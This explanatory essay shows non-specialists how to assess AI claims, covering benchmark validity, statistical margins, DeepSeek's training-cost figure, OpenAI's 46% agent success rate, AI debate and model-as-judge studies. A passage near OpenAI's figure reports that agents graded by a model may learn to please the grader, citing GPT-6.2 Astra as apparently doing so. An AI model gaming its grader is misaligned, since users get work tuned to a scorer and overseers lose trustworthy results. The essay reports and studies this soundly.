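The first question is whether a test is valid, meaning that it measures what people take it to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that many had validity problems, such as a vague definition of the ability they were supposed to test. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) also describes the real-world meaning of benchmark scores as unclear.

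Even a simple label can be unreliable. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* examined benchmarks that test whether a model warns the user only when it should, by pairing the same request with a safe scene and a dangerous one. Three AI judges read the answers and decided whether each contained a warning. The researchers had predicted that every pair of judges would agree on at least 85% of the answers, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed on only 77%.

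The audit also shows why comparisons matter. By one person's labels, a small model called Qwen3.5-2B gave a warning in 75% of the dangerous scenes and 67% of the safe ones. With only 24 pairs of scenes, that difference could easily have been due to chance.

Companies and testers can choose tasks that don't resemble the work people care about. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of its own capabilities index.

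A score can depend heavily on the test conditions, so a claim that leaves them out can mislead. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, had measured 63%. Both figures are correct. R&D World explains that the higher score came from an OpenAI adapter that keeps the model's hidden reasoning between calls. Someone who wants to know what the model can do with the best available software might prefer the 99.9% figure, but it would be unfair to compare it with a rival's score obtained without such an adapter.

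Asking who checked a claim matters most when people rate themselves. More than 1,800 researchers used ChatGPT in an OpenAI pilot, and those surveyed estimated that the same work would have taken nearly twice as long without AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026). They may be right, but people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower.

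The last question can sometimes be answered without technical knowledge. A chart in *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, indicated that Claude Haiku 4.5 had memorised a paper. A commenter noticed that the model came out in October 2025 and the paper in December, so the claim was very unlikely to be right.

### How much a score could vary by luck

Anyone can also estimate the statistical error of a benchmark score. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* unrelated questions right, the 95% margin of error is about

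1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A score of 80% on 500 questions has a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points either way. On 100 questions, the margin is nearly 8 points, so another model that scores 84% may be no better. The margin is wider if the questions come in groups, since a model that misreads one passage may get every question about it wrong. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used statistical tests to compare models.

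The plausible range around a result can change how impressive it sounds. Suppose a study finds that a model works twice as fast as human experts, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 3.6 times as fast. The headline will be "twice as fast", but the model could be only 10% faster.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Investors were reacting to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that seemed close to the best American ones, and to reports that DeepSeek had spent less than $6 million on training.

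The figure was a month old and came from DeepSeek's technical report on an earlier model, V3. DeepSeek had counted 2.788 million hours of work by Nvidia's H800 chips and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

DeepSeek's figure covered the computing for V3's official training, at an assumed price. It didn't cover the further training that turned V3 into R1. In September 2025, the company put that extra cost at only $294,000.

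DeepSeek also stated in the report that the sum excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. It doesn't include salaries either. If a company also made two failed attempts of the same size and spent half the cost of one attempt on small experiments, its computing bill would be $19.5 million. Anyone who read these exclusions could have learned that $5.6 million wasn't the cost of developing the model from scratch.

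DeepSeek's figure is more fairly compared with the cost of training one American model than with the billions that American companies spend on data centres and staff, which is the comparison many people made. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that January that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He was a competitor arguing for tighter export controls, so a reader had reason to be careful. But even on his figures, DeepSeek had trained its model for several times less, which was an impressive saving but not a hundredfold one.

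Outsiders couldn't inspect DeepSeek's records, but they could check whether the number of hours was plausible. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that takes

6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

If a chip performs 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour, the training needs about 2.3 million chip-hours. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million for this stage, so the claim looks reasonable.

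The calculation requires only multiplication but is easy to get wrong. V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, but the formula counts only those the model uses for each token. Someone who used the total would get about 43 million hours and might accuse DeepSeek of hiding more than nine-tenths of its computing.

A non-specialist could therefore have learned in an afternoon what the number meant and that DeepSeek had probably reported it honestly. But they couldn't have learned from the report how much DeepSeek had spent on research, or whether cheaper training was bad for Nvidia. The effect on Nvidia was a question for economists as much as for engineers, because companies might respond to lower costs by training more models.

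### OpenAI's 46%

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, is harder to check because the evidence is inside the company. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents, without human help, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

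The 46% applies to tasks that researchers gave to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) includes the word "delegated" in its summary but not in its headline. If OpenAI's researchers had 1,000 tasks of this length and gave 400 to agents, the agents would have completed 184, which is 46% of the delegated tasks but 18% of the total.

The researchers also chose the tasks, and they may have chosen a different mix in October than in March. OpenAI put the success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If those were the only two kinds of work, and monitoring made up 39% of it, the overall rate would be 46%. If monitoring then grew to 60% of the work, the overall rate would rise to 57% even if the agents hadn't improved. A change in tasks can also lower the rate, since people who trust their agents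 more may give them harder work. To tell how much the agents improved between March and October, a reader would want the success rate for each kind of task in both months.

The two-to-four-hour range is OpenAI's estimate of how long a person would need. METR instead timed people with relevant expertise for its 2025 study of long software tasks. If OpenAI's estimates are 50% too high, some of its "three-hour" tasks take two hours, and agents generally do better on shorter tasks.

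A success rate also isn't the same as time saved. Suppose a researcher spends 15 minutes explaining a three-hour task to an agent and 30 minutes checking the result, and does the whole task herself if the agent fails. On average she spends

0.75 + 0.54 × 3 ≈ 2.4 hours,

which is a saving of about a fifth. If checking takes an hour and a half, the average rises to about 3.4 hours, and she would have been quicker without the agent.

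METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a more direct attempt to measure how much AI helps. Bravansky and Mahamud randomly gave people one of two models and had them all spend eight hours making the same program run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to do as well as the others did in eight. This was a pilot with a single task, and it compared two models rather than AI with no AI. But because the task was fixed, nobody could improve the result by giving the agent easier work.

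It also matters who decides that a task is complete, because agents graded by a model may learn to produce what that model scores highly. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will value, which might not be what the user wanted.

OpenAI sells agents, so it benefits from reporting that they work. But it also published the unflattering 25% success rate, which *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives in its summary as a 75% failure rate. Publishing that figure makes it less likely that the company picked only good results, but it doesn't replace an outside check. OpenAI could let independent engineers draw 100 of the October tasks at random, judge whether the agents had finished them, and time people doing similar tasks. With 100 tasks, the margin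 of error would be about 10 percentage points either way. If the engineers found that agents had completed only 25, the estimate would be wrong.

Someone with no technical training can ask all these questions, but even an outside specialist cannot answer most of them without access to the tasks. A legislator could ask OpenAI for the breakdown by kind of task, or ask one of the public advisory bodies to get it.

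### Debates between models

An AI system might help a non-specialist who can't judge a claim alone. One method is to have two models argue opposite sides. Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about long stories. A judge who couldn't read the story had to choose between two answers. Two models that could read it each defended one answer, and the judge could see which of their quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. For model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

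In Goldman's terms, the quotations turned part of an esoteric argument into something the judges could check. Policy disputes rarely work like this, because a staffer who reads all of a technical paper may still not understand it. A Google DeepMind study by Kenton and colleagues, also from 2024, used weaker models to judge stronger ones. Debate helped when the judge lacked a text that the debaters had, but results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, where the judge had the same information but less ability.

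In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19 after either a debate between two AI models or a conversation with one. They were about 10% more accurate after the debate. The benefit was smaller for people who were initially sceptical of mainstream advice.

Debate also depends on at least one side knowing about the flaw. Two copies of the same model have the same training, so both may miss that a claimed improvement came from longer answers. The judge would then hear arguments only about other points.

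### Asking a model to judge

A simpler method is to ask a model which of two experts is right. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is the closest test of this. It measures how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5, four to each proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

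Before the discussions, the researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After discussion, Baig and colleagues found 68% agreement when they counted only judgements in which a researcher felt strongly confident. They compared these judgements with those of researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussion, so the agreement wasn't just the result of one person persuading another.

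The final test has 92 pairs in which one proposal scored at least two points higher than the other. Human researchers agreed with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, got 60%, and the worst got about 41%.

The study gives little reason to prefer one model's judgement to another's, because chance alone could produce large differences in their scores. If each of the 19 models in the study's main comparison had tossed a coin for 92 pairs, the best would typically have scored about 60% and the worst about 40%. This comparison is rough, because Baig and colleagues averaged each model's answers over several versions of the question. Fable 5's score also rose from 48% to 60% when it did more reasoning, which suggests some real ability.

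Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with the researchers. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, though with so few pairs the margin of error is more than 10 points either way.

The researchers in *TASTE* had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals before the discussions, or six minutes per proposal. A commenter thought neither the people nor the models had enough time and resources to form a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have worked, so the labels record only which ones researchers preferred.

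The models did better or worse for reasons that had nothing to do with the quality of the research. Some changed their estimate by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order. They also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. A staffer can easily test for the first problem by asking again in a new conversation with the order reversed. If the model's answer changes, she should not rely on it for that question.

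### What an AI explanation adds

When a staffer asks a chatbot about OpenAI's 46%, she can check parts of the answer. If the chatbot quotes a sentence that defines a completed task, she can look for it in OpenAI's report. She can redo the arithmetic on a calculator, confirm the dates, and see whether a cited paper exists and has a passage that supports the point. She doesn't need to trust the chatbot on these parts, because she is relying on the report or the calculation.

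Other parts will be opinions. The chatbot might tell her that OpenAI's method is standard, or that the estimate is probably too high. She can't check those, so the chatbot is one more expert whose track record she doesn't know. A good explanation may make her forget this. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared research proposals by AI with papers by people, without knowing which was which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. A non-specialist can judge presentation much more easily than the chance that a research idea will work.

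Asking a second chatbot helps only to the extent that it would disagree when the first is wrong. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so both may repeat the same mistaken news story. If the second would agree 90% of the time when the first is right and 75% of the time when the first is wrong, its agreement multiplies the odds that the first is right by only 1.2.

The staffer can ask the chatbot what she would expect to find if its opinion were correct. It might reply that if researchers had started giving agents easier work, monitoring would make up a larger share of the tasks in October than in March. She can then look for those two shares in the report or ask OpenAI for them. If the chatbot can't suggest anything to look for, she should take the question to a specialist.
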